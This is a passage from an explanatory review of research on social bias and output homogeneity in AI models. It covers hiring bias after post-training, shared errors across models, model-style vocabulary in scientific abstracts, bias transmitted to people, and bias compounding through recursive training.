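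Post-training raised the share of applicants rejected by all ten models from 5.6% to 17.3%. Much of the added agreement probably came from better judgement, because the post-trained models gave more weight to skills and qualifications. But post-training also lowered older applicants' chances of being chosen by 3.6 percentage points on average, with declines in eight of the ten models. The share rejected by all ten ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across groups defined by race, gender and age, mainly because of age. In the OLMo models, supervised fine-tuning produced both the increase in age bias and the largest improvement in judging qualifications.

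Bone and colleagues compare their results with a large field experiment by Kline and colleagues (2022), in which American employers were 2.1% less likely to call back Black applicants than white ones. The discrimination varied greatly between firms, so a Black applicant could still find employers who did not discriminate. An older applicant facing eight models with the same bias has fewer alternatives. The comparison is loose, though, because the models were tested for age bias with a forced choice between two invented people, while the field experiment tested for racial bias with real job applications.

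### How alike the models are

Kim and colleagues measured how often two models gave the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Pairs drawn from 71 models on one public leaderboard did so 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

Random guessing is a weak comparison because question writers make some wrong answers more tempting than others, so people will also agree more than a third of the time. The finding that accuracy increases the similarity is more informative, since it doesn't depend on the chance level.

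A similar problem affects *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about whether an event would happen. It measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the models' errors. But the errors of two models on the same question both include the same outcome, so they are correlated even if the forecasts are unrelated. If half the events happen, and two forecasters independently pick probabilities with an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 20 points, their errors have a correlation of 0.86. The reported correlations are therefore not evidence of a shared bias without a comparison with human forecasters.

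The best-known claim that models produce similar output concerns open-ended writing. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 requests based on real conversations with chatbots, and collected 50 responses to each request from every model. They measured similarity by comparing embeddings of the responses. The average similarity between two models' responses to the same request ranged from 71% to 82%. Some phrases matched word for word, such as "Elevate your iPhone with our", which DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used when asked to describe a collection of phone cases.

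In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that any two sensible responses to the same request will share a topic and vocabulary. Using responses supplied by Jiang and colleagues, they measured pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". The typical similarity was 70 to 72%, about the same as the lowest average between two models. A similarity of 71% sounds very high because responses to unrelated requests have a similarity of only 10 to 20%.

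Some of the effect remained in the stricter comparison. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 80%, compared with 61% of the pairs that Jiang and colleagues drew from single models. That result concerns a model repeating itself, so it is weak evidence about whether different companies' models agree.

The content of the responses is better evidence of agreement. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each response compared time to. Of the responses from 43 of the original models, 90% compared time to a river, as did 81% of those from 15 other models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Responses about time were among the least varied of those on the 12 topics they tested, so these figures are close to a worst case.

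People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may have inherited their preference for this metaphor. Neither study measured how often people choose it today. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect responses from crowd workers, but abandoned the data because they suspected that a language model had written most of it. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett (2025), who found that models' answers to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did.

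The similarity between models therefore depends on the subject. The two image generators that Balestri tested had almost the same racial default but opposite gender defaults, so switching from one to the other would avoid the first one's gender bias but not its racial bias.

### Model vocabulary in scientific writing

The crowd workers' responses suggest how far model output has spread into writing that readers take to be human. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) estimated how far it has spread in science, using more than 15 million biomedical abstracts published between 2010 and 2024. They adapted a method that epidemiologists use to estimate pandemic deaths, which compares actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years.

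For each word, they used its frequency in 2021 and 2022 to predict the share of 2024 abstracts that would contain it, then compared the prediction with the actual share. "Delves" was more than twenty times as common as predicted. To estimate how many abstracts were affected, they combined many such words into a list. If 20% of abstracts are predicted to contain at least one word from the list but 33.5% do, something new must have put those words into at least 13.5% of abstracts.

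Authors used language models on at least 13.5% of abstracts from 2024, and on up to 40% in some groups of papers, according to the published estimate. This is a minimum because an author can use a model without keeping any of the listed words. The method can't identify which abstracts were written with a model, and some authors may have picked up the words from reading. But the words that surged in 2024 support the explanation that authors used models, because they were mostly verbs and adjectives that suit any subject, whereas those that surged during the COVID-19 pandemic were mostly nouns about the disease.

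Chatbots often use the word "delves", but scientists rarely wrote it before chatbots were common, so the habit did not start with the people whose abstracts now contain it. This is a change in style, and the study did not test whether the models also changed what the abstracts claim.

### People who work with a biased system

Experiments can test whether models also change people's judgements. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose applicants for 16 occupations with simulated AI recommendations. They set the strength and direction of the system's racial preference, so they could trace any change in people's choices to that preference. Participants who had no AI help, or a system with no racial preference, chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates. When the system preferred a group, participants chose that group up to 90% of the time.

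As Marin-Llobet and colleagues summarise the results, people copied a model's moderate racial preference almost exactly and resisted only when the bias was extreme and obvious. Even then, their resistance was weak. Taking an implicit association test before the task increased their selection of applicants who didn't fit the usual stereotype for the job by 13%.

The experiment is clear evidence that an AI system can give people a bias they don't otherwise show. It also suggests that having people check a model's recommendations offers little protection against moderate biases, which are the hardest to notice. But the participants had no stake in the result, and a recruiter who has to work with the person hired might check more carefully.

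In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied how bias passes from people to a model and back, in a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In one experiment, people briefly saw 12 faces and judged whether the group looked more happy or more sad. The correct answer was "more sad" half the time, but people initially chose it 53% of the time, and a neural network trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time.

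The network amplified the bias because the answers were inconsistent. When the faces are hard to tell apart, a network can reduce its errors by choosing the more common answer more often, as classifiers do when the evidence is weak. A network trained on correct answers didn't develop the bias.

A new group of participants then did the task and saw the network's answer after giving their own. Their share of "more sad" answers rose from about 50% before the interaction to about 56% during it. Seeing other people's answers had no such effect. Participants were about three times as likely to change their minds when they disagreed with the AI as when they disagreed with a person. They also underestimated how much the biased system had influenced them.

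The effect depends on the system's quality. In a task about the direction of moving dots, people became more accurate when they worked with an accurate system and more biased when they worked with a biased one. In another experiment, participants saw Stable Diffusion images of financial managers, most of them white men. Afterwards, they picked a white man as the most likely financial manager in about 38% of choices, up from about 32% before. These changes appeared within a single session, and the experiments don't show how long they last in everyday life.

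### When output becomes training data

Text and images that models produce end up on the web, where developers collect data for later models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied an extreme version of this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a similar dataset, fine-tuned the next model on that, and repeated this. Rare content disappeared first, and later models produced repetitive or meaningless text. After nine rounds, the model responded to a passage about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

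Rare views can disappear even if every model learns perfectly. Suppose 1% of people hold a view, and a model generates 100 answers, each with an independent 1% chance of expressing it. The chance that none of them does is 0.99^100, or about 37%. In that case, a model trained only on those answers cannot learn the view, and neither can later models trained only on its answers.

This kind of loss reduces variety without favouring the majority on average. In a long series of perfect learners that starts from a 55/45 split, with each trained only on a sample of the previous one's output, one view eventually disappears. The majority view survives in 55% of such series and the minority view in 45%. A bias grows steadily in one direction only if each model also exaggerates it.

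Decoding at a temperature of 0.5, which squares the odds of a one-token answer, is enough to do this. The middle column of the table shows the share of output that favours the majority view when each new model learns exactly from the previous model's output. The right-hand column shows that share when half of every training set after the first consists of human answers, split 55/45.

| Model | Trained only on the previous model's output | Half human data |
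|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 60% |
| Second | 69% | 65% |
| Third | 83% | 69% |
| Fourth | 96% | 73% |
| After many more | 100% | 84% |

Human data stops the majority view from taking over completely, but the bias still ends up much stronger than in the first model.

In experiments, keeping human data limits the damage. Shumailov and colleagues found only minor deterioration when they kept 10% of the original data in each round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that replacing all the old data is unrealistic, because text already on the web remains when new text is added. They compared replacing the data in each round with adding each model's output to everything collected before. For a simple linear model, they proved that the error grows without limit if the data is replaced but stays below a fixed bound if the data accumulates. They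 found the same difference in experiments with language models, image models and models of molecules.

A bound on the overall error doesn't guarantee that a social bias stays small, and the direct evidence on social bias is mixed. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) found that successive models trained on one another's output could lose representation of minority groups and become less fair, even when the first dataset was unbiased. In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) replaced increasing shares of two image collections with pictures from Stable Diffusion and trained new models on the mixtures. Bias did not rise consistently, and on some tasks it fell.

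Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe a larger loop, in which biased output shapes people's decisions and the results of those decisions become training data, so that biases compound with each generation. Wilson and colleagues support the first step, and the training experiments show that the last step can strengthen a bias. But Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite no study that follows a bias through the whole loop. Developers also filter data and change how they train models between generations, which may weaken or reverse a bias.

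### Whether each generation is more biased

Marin-Llobet and colleagues also write that many biases appear to be increasing with each new generation of models. One of their examples is the hiring game with invented groups, in which newer and larger models generally sorted people more than their predecessors had. The increase in age bias that Bone and colleagues found is not evidence for this claim, because they compared two stages of the same model.

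Gupta and Brown tested four generations of Stable Diffusion with the same prompts for 20 occupations, producing 2,000 images with each.

| | SD 1.5 | SD 2.1 | SDXL | SD 3 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images showing men | 77.0% | 77.3% | 81.0% | 70.1% |
| Women's share compared with the workforce, in points | −27.1 | −27.6 | −31.2 | −20.4 |
| Average distance from an even split, in points | 28.9 | 31.5 | 32.5 | 29.1 |

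None of the three measures rises consistently from the oldest model to the newest. The newest model is the least biased when compared with the workforce, but the oldest is the least biased, by a small margin, when compared with an even split. SD 3 Medium shows more women overall but sorts men and women more sharply by occupation. It produced female majorities in seven of the ten historically female occupations, compared with two to four in the earlier models, while the share of men among pilots rose to 98%.

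The images were all 512 pixels square, although SDXL and SD 3 Medium were designed for larger ones, so the differences between generations may partly reflect this size. But the results still show that bias does not always grow from one generation to the next. A developer can reduce one bias while making another worse, even within one family of models.
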